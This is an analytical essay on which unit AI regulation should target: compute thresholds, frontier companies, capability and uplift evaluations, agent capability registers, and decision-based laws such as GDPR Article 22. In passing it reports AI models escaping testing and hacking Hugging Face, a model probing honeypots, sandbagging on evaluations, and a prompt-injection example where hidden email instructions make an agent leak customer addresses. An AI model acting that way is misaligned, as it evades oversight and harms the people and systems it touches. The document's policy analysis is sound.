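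California may change its definitions. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page sets out a yearly review, with the first recommendations due by 1 January 2027, but the department can only advise the legislature. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which it once opposed, after its own models escaped from testing and hacked the AI company Hugging Face (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November, *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) still listed which companies to cover as one of California's open design choices.

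### The argument in 2024

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argued that compute was the most suitable metric then available for a first filter. It correlates with models' capabilities and risks, developers can estimate it early, and outsiders can verify it. In their scheme, a model above the threshold would be examined more closely, and the results of tests and risk assessments would inform the next steps. They did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

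California's legislators later wrote similar criteria into SB 53. When the Department of Technology reviews the definitions, it must consider how early a developer can tell that it is covered, how simple the test is and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Compute does fairly well on all three. A test based on dangerous capabilities would do worse, because nobody can run it before the model exists.

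In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Hooker (2024) concluded that the compute thresholds governments had set were shortsighted and likely to fail to reduce risk. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that policymakers overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities will appear at which scale.

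Heim and Koessler also called compute an imperfect proxy, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears. It matters most for dangerous models below the threshold, because a filter that relies only on compute gives nobody a reason to examine them further. A harmless model above the threshold means some paperwork and perhaps some testing for its provider. The developments since 2024 are mostly relevant to the dangerous models that a threshold misses.

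### Reasoning, distillation and falling costs

In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Google, the Chinese company DeepSeek and most other leading developers soon copied the approach. Models like o1 do better on many tasks when they use more computing power per question (*inference compute*). Alongside o1, OpenAI released a much smaller model, o1-mini, which could beat many frontier models at maths and coding. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in both. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that training either mini model took as much as 10^26 FLOP.

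A training threshold can leave out more compute than it counts, as a rough calculation shows. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so the example model would use about 8 × 10^16 FLOP to answer one hard question with 100,000 tokens of reasoning. A billion such questions would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, more than twice the compute used to train the model, and none of it would count towards any of the legal thresholds.

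This is good evidence that training compute has become a worse measure of what a model can do, but weaker evidence against the filter for finding the leading companies' biggest models. The filter misses small models, but Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves expect the most powerful models of the next few years to exceed any threshold a legislature sets today.

*Distillation* widens this gap. A developer trains a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", and the student can come close to the teacher's abilities with far less training. The Commission does not count the compute used to train the teacher, though it does count compute used to generate private synthetic data.

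Suppose the developer of the example model uses it to write 10 trillion tokens of text, keeps the text private, and trains a student with 20 billion parameters on it. Writing the text takes 8 × 10^24 FLOP and training the student takes 1.2 × 10^24, for a total of 9.2 × 10^24, just under the EU threshold. If the developer had instead generated 12 trillion tokens and discarded the worst 2 trillion before training, the total would be 1.08 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. The selection might make the student slightly better, but it would hardly turn a safe model into one with systemic risk.

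New York's 2025 bill, also on the State Senate's website, addressed this problem by counting any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model itself. The amended Act's definitions have no such clause, and neither do California's. Curl suggests that California may need to count the teacher's compute, but accepts that regulators would have trouble tracing it. Tracing should be fairly easy when a company distils a model from its own teacher, because the company has the records. It would be much harder when a company bought the teacher's answers through another firm's paid service.

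Training methods also improve, so developers need less compute for the same result. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* puts the historical pace at a doubling of efficiency about every 16 months. At that pace, a developer could match the abilities of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP using about 6 × 10^25 FLOP after one year, and using the example model's 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP after two. The threshold would have to fall by about 40% a year to keep covering models with the same abilities.

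As computing gets cheaper and companies buy more chips, more models that aren't at the frontier exceed fixed compute thresholds. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 FLOP and between 45 and 148 above 10^26. A threshold set at one-tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would capture a steadier 14 to 16 new models a year.

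A fixed compute threshold therefore covers a growing number of large, unremarkable models and misses small ones that are very good at particular things. Raising it would exclude more of the large models but miss more of the small ones, and lowering it would do the opposite. Legislators can add a second test to exclude some large models, as the backers of SB 1047 did by limiting the bill to models that cost at least $100 million to train, but such a test doesn't extend the law to small models with dangerous abilities.

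LawAI's *Scoping and Definitions Comments* (2025), sent to California's policy working group, accepted that numerical thresholds are especially likely to become obsolete but still defended them because policy should be narrow and thresholds help make it so. This seems right if someone can correct the mistakes when a threshold covers a model it shouldn't or misses one it should cover. The EU has a procedure for each. A provider whose model is over 10^25 FLOP but far behind the leaders can try to rebut the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. This should get easier as the leaders advance, because the legal definition of those capabilities moves with them. The Commission can also designate a capable model that falls below the line. California has neither procedure. If a distilled model with dangerous abilities came out at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, the state would have to pass a new law to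 cover it.

### The company as the unit

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose classifying companies instead of models. Their sample wording defines a "covered frontier developer" as anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. The figure is only an illustration. They estimate that five to ten firms in the United States work at the frontier and expect this group to change more slowly than the models it produces.

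Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, which US regulators supervise partly according to their size. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal processes fail. By contrast, it makes sense to approve drugs one at a time, because what a manufacturer does later does not usually make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous. They think frontier AI is more like banking, because a developer keeps changing its models, the software around them and the way it monitors them.

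A rule about companies can cover risks that are not properties of any model. For example, a developer might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might abolish an internal safety committee without telling anyone, or privately use a powerful model to trade on financial markets. The danger from such trading depends partly on the firm's other systems and staff.

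Combinations of models cause a similar problem. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with two models. One is a very capable agent with no secret knowledge about biological weapons, and the other is a weak model that has such knowledge. Each might pass its own assessment, but an employee who connected them could create a serious risk. Hundreds of small models working in parallel could also create a serious risk, even if each is below every compute threshold. Assessing each model separately will miss these risks, just as testing only the ranker in the hiring product would miss the parser's mistakes.

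A company-based rule also avoids the question of when a changed model counts as new. Under a model-based rule, a developer has to publish a report for each new release, so lawyers must decide whether a fine-tuned version with extra tools is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have the developer report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also disclose any decision likely to bring a large gain in capability or a substantial risk of severe harm.

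California's SB 53 already goes partway in this direction. It resembles a hybrid law that Ball and Ramakrishnan had described two months before it passed, in which one large model brings the whole company under the rules. They called such a law a sensible intermediate step. Under SB 53, a large developer's framework has to cover its security practices, internal governance and private use of models as well as the testing of new releases. However, the framework and the duty to report incidents apply only to the developer's *frontier* models. If a swarm of small models caused a disaster, the law would encourage but not require the developer to report it.

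The choice between revenue and research spending also affects which companies a threshold covers. Revenue includes income from businesses unrelated to AI, such as holiday rentals or furniture, while a young AI company can spend billions of dollars of investors' money before it sells anything. The table applies three tests to four imaginary companies, all assumed to do business in both the EU and California.

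| Company | EU systemic-risk duties | Large frontier developer in California | Ball and Ramakrishnan's $1 billion test |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI company with $10 billion in revenue, $8 billion in AI research spending and a model at 3 × 10^26 FLOP | Yes, by presumption | Yes | Covered |
| Start-up with $50 million in revenue, $2 billion in AI research spending and a model at 2 × 10^26 | Yes, by presumption | No, only the lighter duties | Covered |
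| Travel company with $10 billion in revenue that lightly fine-tunes a downloaded model of 2 × 10^26 | No | Unclear | Not covered |
| Small laboratory that spends $30 million and distils a strong model at 5 × 10^24 | Only if the Commission designates it | No | Not covered |

The spending test gives the more sensible answer for the start-up and the travel company, but it doesn't help with the small laboratory. This is the objection Ball and Ramakrishnan take most seriously. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law that covers ten rich companies won't be adequate. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" to the risks outside those companies. They mention restrictions on who may possess powerful models but worry about personal liberty and doubt that such restrictions would work without close international cooperation. They are more confident about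 spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure, probably with the help of frontier models. California's legislators likewise wrote in the findings of SB 53 that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that the state may then need another law.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder case than Ball and Ramakrishnan's paper suggests. Their argument for regulating companies relies heavily on continuous monitoring, since they think no model is safe in itself. A company can monitor, change or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. Once it has published the parameters, it can't do any of this to the copies that other people run. A company-based rule could still require thorough testing before publication. After that, the people who could prevent harm are mostly those who run the copies, and hardly any of them would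 meet a threshold of $1 billion in annual research spending.

A high spending threshold could either weaken or protect incumbents. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that it protects competition because it spares start-ups the cost of compliance. This is probably true for a company that spends $20 million. But a company whose spending grows from $900 million to $1.1 billion takes on all the duties at once, just as it starts to compete with leaders that already have compliance departments. California's lighter tier makes this increase in duties smaller, at least for companies with a model above 10^26 operations. Another risk is that a regulator with only ten companies to supervise will get most of its expertise from them and write rules that suit the way they already work.

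Companies might also split themselves up to stay below a size threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators have long dealt with this tactic in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that it would be obvious in such a small industry. SB 53 addresses it by counting the combined revenue of a company and all its affiliates.

A spending test still requires a definition of a model. To decide which spending counts, an accountant has to separate general-purpose AI research from everything else a technology company does. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording covers work on models meant to have "adaptability or reasoning capabilities comparable to or surpassing that of typical human cognition". A company that spends $1.5 billion a year on AI, including $600 million on software for self-driving cars, would have good reason to argue that the $600 million doesn't count.

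## What do capability evaluations measure?

Training compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Once a model exists, its developer can test its abilities directly, and the leading companies rely heavily on such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers that have published safety policies built around *capability thresholds*, levels at which a specific ability would pose severe risk and require new safeguards.

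### From a feared harm to a safeguard

To set a threshold, a company starts with a harm it fears and works out what abilities a model would need to cause that harm. It then tests the model for those abilities and adds safeguards if the tests find them. OpenAI went through this whole process with a model called Astra in August and September 2026.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers events that would kill or seriously injure thousands of people or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. In cybersecurity, OpenAI fears that someone could use a model to hack military or industrial systems, or OpenAI's own infrastructure.

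The framework has two levels of capability, High and Critical. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit *zero-day* flaws (ones the software's maker doesn't know about) in many well-protected systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. Some of those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, so OpenAI built a new version from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process. Experts then had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke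 out of the browser to run commands on the computer, and it went from an ordinary user's rights to full control of the operating system.

OpenAI began adding safeguards before the tests were finished. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level. Its framework calls for halting development at that level until the company has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet its new security requirements. It also limited the advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and trained Astra to refuse more requests for help with attacks. The training raised the refusal rate on one set of tests to 91.5%, compared with 59% for Sol. OpenAI released the model on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

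Capability tests are mainly useful for ruling risks out. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines a "critical capability level" as the minimal set of capabilities a model must have to cause severe harm along one of the main foreseeable paths. A model that lacks them can't cause the harm that way, so Google treats a model below all its thresholds as an acceptable risk. A model above a threshold may still never harm anyone, because its safeguards work or because nobody tries to misuse it. Testers can wrongly rule out a risk if they miss an ability the model has, or if the harm comes by a path nobody foresaw.

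### What the three companies count

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in version 3.4, differs from the other two frameworks in what it counts and when.

| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google (April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Areas with thresholds | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment |
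| What a threshold describes | What AI systems can do and, for misalignment, how people use them | What a model can do, in some cases with tools | The minimal capabilities for severe harm, with some lower levels for lesser harm |
| When the company assesses risk | Every three to six months for all publicly deployed models, with extra reports on much more capable ones | Before any new or changed deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold | Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, and again for materially more capable versions |

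Each company chooses which dangerous abilities to look for. OpenAI tracks a capability only if it can be measured and has a plausible path to a harm that is severe, new since about 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a category in 2025 because it did not meet these criteria, while Google has an exploratory threshold for manipulation. A model that is unusually good at changing people's beliefs could therefore cross a threshold at Google, while OpenAI would have no threshold for that ability. Anthropic has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

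Anthropic's table of thresholds has the heading "capability or usage". Its misalignment threshold applies to AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. The same model could be below this threshold when it answers emails for a furniture shop and above it when it helps Anthropic train the next model. The threshold depends partly on permissions and context, which no test of the model alone can measure.

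GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy tied fixed capability levels to required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards weren't ready in time. Since February 2026, the company has instead published "Risk Reports", in which it uses all the evidence to argue that its models' risks are justified. It no longer tries to specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. One reason appears in its log of policy changes, where Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that a model had crossed its threshold for automated research, and that the judgement was "more subjective than we would like". A written argument can take account of more than a fixed test can, but it is harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic requires an outside review of a report only if the report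 covers highly capable models and its public version leaves out important information, or if the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the policy, asks for one.

For AI research, all three companies consider evidence from inside the company as well as test scores. Anthropic's threshold is met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. One of Google's critical levels applies when a model "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. Google reasons that outsiders may put more effort into finding a model's dangerous abilities than Google's testers do, but are unlikely to put much more effort into AI research than Google does, so its own rate of progress is good evidence of how much a model can speed up that research. In October,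 Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of its AI research, though some parts were becoming automated.

The current version of OpenAI's framework is older than those of the other two companies. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised a revision that would better reflect "the environments in which [its future models] operate".

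### A model's score is the score of a system

Nobody can test a model entirely on its own. The testers have to write a prompt, choose the tools, set a limit on computing and decide how many attempts to allow, so they always test a system built around the model. If they try several systems and report the best result, then:

reported score of model M ≈ max score(M, s), over every system s in T

Here T is the set of systems the testers tried. After release, people will try other systems, and some may work better. The reported score is therefore closer to a minimum than a maximum. OpenAI treats any single round of testing as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in use.

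Before release, evaluators use *elicitation* to raise the lower bound that tests give on a model's capabilities. OpenAI tests with the most powerful settings, the best available scaffolds and a version of the model that almost never refuses. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it may also fine-tune the model, since an attacker could do the same.

Even a simple technique can change an evaluation's result a lot. In "best-of-N", for example, the model makes N attempts and the tester keeps the best. If a model solves a task on 10% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. This helps a hacker, who can easily tell which exploit works, more than someone growing cells in a laboratory, who may need weeks to find out which of 20 suggestions was right. In 2024, Anthropic disclosed that some of its evaluations had lacked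 basic elicitation techniques such as best-of-N, though it thought the risk of having badly underestimated its models was low.

The formula is only approximate, partly because scores are noisy. If testers try 30 scaffolds on a 20-question test, the highest score will probably be due partly to luck. Rerunning the top scaffold on new questions would correct for this.

ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, shows how much the system matters. It places a model in unfamiliar environments, all of which humans can solve. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the ARC Prize organisation, which runs the test, verified the perfect score. If T contains only the standard setup, adding the adapted one raises the reported score by almost 30 points.

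The setup can also change how models rank. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, according to *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, also by Mowshowitz. That is higher than Astra's score on the standard setup but lower than the 100% Astra scored on an adapted one. A buyer comparing the two models should use the same setup for both, or at least give both teams the same chance to adapt it. For a safety tester who wants to know what a determined person could get out of Astra, the 100% score is more useful.

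The cyber results for the earlier Astra need a similar qualification, because OpenAI measured them with the access it gives approved users for defensive security work, not with the default product. That access makes sense for testing whether a model has reached a capability threshold, since the company needs to know which capabilities its safeguards restrict. But the scores would be a poor basis for estimating how often an ordinary customer's agent will break into a computer system.

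### Gains that testing before release can miss

Testing before release works best if most of a model's abilities come from its training. Researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI argue in *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) that training accounts for a shrinking share of those abilities. They use the term *non-model gains* for improvements in capability that do not come from pre-training or standard post-training. There are three main kinds.

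**Inference gain** comes from using more inference compute, by letting the model reason for longer or running many attempts in parallel. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that let a small Qwen model, with about 4 billion parameters, match larger reasoning models such as o3-mini. They also cite DeepSeek-V3.2, which beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

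Early testing is less reliable because someone who gets past a model's safeguards may use more compute on a problem than the testers did and find abilities they missed. An attacker could also avoid the safeguards by running a weaker downloadable model for longer. The stronger model's safeguards don't prevent this, even if its developer tested it well.

**Systems gain** comes from what people build around the model, such as tools, elaborate prompts and teams of agents. Most products built on a model do not extend the limits of what AI can do, but some systems do. Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, which gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent based on a language model to discover a zero-day vulnerability. In autumn 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex scaffold around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, for its own hacking.

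A scaffold costs less to build than a new model, and anyone can copy the design once it is published. A good scaffold can improve models that passed their tests months earlier. Better models also make more complicated scaffolds worthwhile, which gives testers more combinations to try.

**Asset gain** comes from combining a model with something its testers did not have, such as classified data, specialised hardware or a government's weapons expertise. An intelligence agency with a private list of software flaws might get far more out of a model than OpenAI's testers could. The testers can't measure the gain because they can't get the asset. Goemans and colleagues cite research in which specialised data improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in pre-training compute, but acknowledge that the effect of restricted assets is very hard to estimate. This gap concerns only the few,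 mostly powerful organisations that hold such assets.

In the formula, an inference gain means running a system with a bigger budget than the testers allowed. A systems gain means building a system that was not in T. An asset gain means using a system that the testers could not have included in T. Real cases often combine these gains. For example, an agent that searches for software flaws needs good tools and enough computing to try many exploits.

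Goemans and colleagues expect further gains from giving models robot bodies and from letting them keep learning after release. Widespread use can also produce effects that can't be predicted by testing one model, such as a chain of failures among trading agents.

The base model still limits what any scaffold or extra computing can achieve, and most of the impressive demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. Goemans and colleagues accept this, and want to add to model testing rather than replace it. But they argue that as easily accessible capabilities improve, more people can do dangerous things, even if only the best models can do the most dangerous ones.

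Results on ARC-AGI-3 give the objection some support. When the test came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1%. By November, Astra reached 70.3% on the standard setup, and the adapted setup added the rest. If the standard setup changed little over that period, better models contributed more than twice as much to the gain as the adapted setup did. Testing each new model is still the best way to spot an ability that has never existed before. The reply is more convincing about the later spread of that ability to cheaper models and less skilled users.

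Goemans and colleagues also suggest that testers ask what a person with given resources could get a model to do in a given time, which is more manageable than finding the most the model could ever do. For example, a company might specify an attacker with $50,000 and three months, and build the systems that attacker could build. The result would go out of date as methods improved, so the company would have to test its released models again.

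### Capability, propensity and uplift

A capability test doesn't measure a model's propensities or *uplift*, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model's help.

OpenAI measured capability and propensity separately for Astra. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test that agents had been taking when they hacked Hugging Face earlier in the summer. It then added "honeypots", tempting targets that would show whether a model attacked the surrounding security infrastructure instead of doing its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to access the honeypots in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. Astra was the better hacker, so someone who knew only the capability scores would have expected more trouble from it, but at least in these tests it was much less inclined to hack something it shouldn't.

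Capability testers look for the best result a model can achieve in any setup, while propensity testers measure how often a behaviour occurs in realistic conditions. Both kinds of test can mislead if the model detects that it is being tested. It might leave a honeypot alone because it has detected the trap, or deliberately do badly on a capability test, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging as a research category. More elicitation may not help if a model is sandbagging, so OpenAI would then either find a way to overcome it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's capability.

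Uplift is the improvement in people's performance when they use AI. If 30% of people complete a task with AI and 25% complete it without, the uplift is five percentage points. A model that can describe every step of a procedure may still provide no uplift, because the same information is in textbooks or because people fail at the physical work. The same model could also have a different uplift under each company's policy, because the policies use different baselines. OpenAI compares help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, and Google uses a world without generative AI. For novel weapons, Anthropic gives the example of a world with the best AI models of 2023.

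The most direct evidence on uplift for novices comes from a randomised trial by Hong and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked in a real laboratory on a series of tasks that together resemble a method for making a virus from genetic material. Participants were randomly assigned to have access to AI models or only to the internet.

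The AI made no significant difference to how many people completed the core set of tasks. About four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or increased it substantially.

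So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main outcome. Even if ten people in the AI group had completed them, twice as many as in the internet group, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The result is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but much weaker evidence that they gave no help at all.

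The 2025 trial is weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026, and it doesn't prove that they are safe. Those models might explain a failed experiment better, or notice a mistake in a photograph of the bench. But part of the difficulty in 2025 was probably manual skill, which a better chatbot can't fully supply. The trial still shows that strong scores on written biology tests may not translate into success at the bench. Measuring the current gap between the two would require repeating the trial with current models, and possibly again a year later. The original took eight months from its first experiments to publication, longer than the time between some generations of models.

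### Classifying agents by what they can do

Unlike the company that trained the model, an organisation that buys an agent can't run a laboratory trial, but it still needs to know which of its agents deserve the most attention. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) proposes the Agentic Risk and Capability Framework for this purpose. Khoo and Foo work at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency.

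In this framework, a capability is an action that an agent can carry out on its own with the tools and resources it has. AI developers use the word differently. The model in the furniture shop's customer-service tool could probably write a payment instruction for any bank, but the tool has the capability to pay refunds only because the shop connected it to a payment system.

| Group | Capabilities |
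|---|---|
| Cognitive | Planning; delegating to other agents; choosing tools |
| Interaction | Conversation; images, audio and video; official communication; business transactions; internet search; operating a computer; other software interfaces |
| Operational | Running code; managing files and data; managing systems |

Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to tools as a unit of analysis because tools are too numerous and change too quickly. Several products let an agent search the web, and a single connection to the code-hosting site GitHub can let it read and change code. A rule about web search covers all the search products, including new ones. Managers without technical training can also more easily understand risks that come from actions, such as sending a payment.

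The framework also covers an agent's components, such as its model and memory, and its design, including access controls and monitoring. An organisation then keeps a register of risks, which lists each risk's source, way of failing, resulting hazard and recommended controls. For the furniture shop, one entry might describe a fraudster who gets a refund by hiding instructions in an email. The source would be the capability for business transactions, the failure outside manipulation and the hazard fraud. The $100 limit is a suitable control.

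The shop could fill in most of this register in an afternoon, without a benchmark. But a list of capabilities does not show how good the agent is at each one. A simple script-writing assistant and an agent with Astra's hacking skills would both get an entry for running code. The organisation would have to get each agent's skill level from the developer's own evaluations and record it under the model component.

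Combinations of capabilities are harder to handle because the risk depends on which capabilities a system has. Their number is a reasonable first guess at the risk, and Khoo and colleagues argue that systems with more capabilities are inherently riskier. Suppose the shop's agent can read emails from strangers, look up customer records and send emails. A stranger could email it hidden instructions to send back a list of customers' addresses. This attack needs all three capabilities, so removing any of them would stop it. Another agent that can plan, edit images and run code in a sealed environment also has three capabilities, but no obvious way to leak anything.

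The register doesn't deal very well with risks that depend on a combination of capabilities, because it assigns each risk to one source. In one example, Khoo and colleagues describe an agent that picks up malicious instructions from a website. They list internet access as the source and all the safety and security hazards as possible results. The result depends on what else the agent can do. An agent that can only summarise web pages might give a user a false summary, while one that can also make payments might empty an account. With 13 capabilities there are 78 pairs and 286 sets of three, too many to assess individually, though most are probably harmless. It would be more practical to start with a harm, such as leaked addresses, and ask which capabilities an agent would need to cause it.

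AI developers account for a few combinations of capabilities that they already fear. Google has a threshold for models whose combined stealth and awareness of their situation are enough to undermine human control. OpenAI's framework has no separate tracked threshold for the ability to act autonomously for long periods, but OpenAI worries that a model with both this ability and strong hacking skills could get around its safeguards. After release, a customer can create other combinations by connecting an agent to a new tool or a second model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a capable agent paired with a weak model that knows about biological weapons. Each model's developer might have tested its own product thoroughly without knowing that anyone had connected the two.

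## What does regulating by decision cover?

Several laws use individual decisions as their unit of regulation. They apply when software contributes to a *consequential decision*, meaning one with legal or similarly serious effects on a person, such as a hiring or lending decision. When a bank turns someone down for a loan, the relevant facts are what the model predicted about that applicant and what the bank did with the prediction, while a capability test can show only how well the model predicts repayment across borrowers. Each law has to define how much the software must contribute and how serious the effect must be, and these thresholds differ considerably between laws.

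### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

Article 22 of the EU's GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The GDPR's preamble gives the examples of automatically refusing an online credit application and recruiting online without human intervention. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can request human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

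The word "solely" lets a company avoid the rule by having an employee sign off each result. A German case concerned a less obvious way to avoid it, in which one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells businesses scores that estimate how likely people are to pay. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

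If that argument had succeeded, OQ could not have obtained an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have had to explain its logic because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not have explained the logic because it did not know it. The German court that referred the case was worried about this gap, and the EU court closed it by ruling that producing the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it (as quoted by the law firm Michalsons) to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. This was the Court's first interpretation of Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The case then went back to the German court, which had to decide whether national law authorises such scoring.

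The ruling makes a score's legal status depend on how someone else uses it. Suppose one bank refuses everyone who scores below 600, and another weighs the same score against three years of bank statements. SCHUFA has made an automated decision about the first bank's applicants but perhaps not about the second's, though it ran the same calculation for both. The Court gave no percentage for "strongly". The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost all cases. That is good evidence of reliance but not conclusive, because a careful loan officer who saw the same unpaid debts might have refused most of those people too.

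The European Commission has since proposed weakening Article 22 as part of a package of changes to data law. A draft compromise among member states dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*, a commentary from a network of digital rights groups.

### Colorado, California and New York City

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, regulated high-risk AI systems, much as the EU does, but it never took effect. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law about decisions and dropped the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) explains. The new law is due to start on 1 January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned in May that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay it.

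Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions in education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential public services. The decision must affect someone's access, eligibility, selection or pay, or set terms so unfavourable that they are likely to limit access. The software must also "materially influence" the decision, which means that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for instance by ranking or scoring people.

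It is hard to know whether a score affected the outcome when a person also read the file. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) therefore proposed presuming that an output was influential if it concerned the individual, the decision-maker saw it or used it to screen what she saw, and the outcome was consistent with it. The lender or employer could rebut this presumption, and the department offered two versions of what a rebuttal would have to show.

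Under the stricter version, a score is trivial only if its impact was trifling or incidental. A judgement that the loan officer recorded before she saw the score would be good evidence of this. Under the looser version, a score may be trivial if other information played a significantly larger role. The officer could look at the score first, as long as she then analysed substantial other evidence, understood it and had the authority to decide.

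Crenshaw (2026) writes in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission from the US Chamber of Commerce, that the October draft of the rules adopted the looser version. Crenshaw still objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because an officer who independently reaches the same answer as the model will trigger it. The logic is sound, since an officer and a model that are both good at spotting bad risks will usually agree, even if neither relies on the other. But somebody has to carry the burden of proof, and it makes sense for the lender to do so because it has the records. Consumer groups, including EPIC, asked the state for stronger rules. The attorney general has to adopt final rules by 1 January.

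California's rules on automated decision-making apply from the same day but set a much higher threshold for the software they cover. It must "substantially replace" human decision-making, which means that the business uses the output to make a significant decision without human involvement (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026, *A view from DC*). A human counts as involved only if she knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. A reviewer who meets these conditions takes the system outside the rules, but an employee who approves outputs without analysing them does not. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, even careful human review does not change a system's risk class.

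New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers only hiring and promotion. An employer that uses a tool to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion must have an independent auditor test the tool for bias, and must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The city's rules interpret the quoted phrase narrowly, requiring that the tool's score be the sole basis for the decision, count for more than any other criterion, or be able to override conclusions from other sources, including people.

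| Law | How much the software must contribute | How serious the effect must be |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It is the sole basis, or a third party draws strongly on its score | Legal or similarly significant, in any field |
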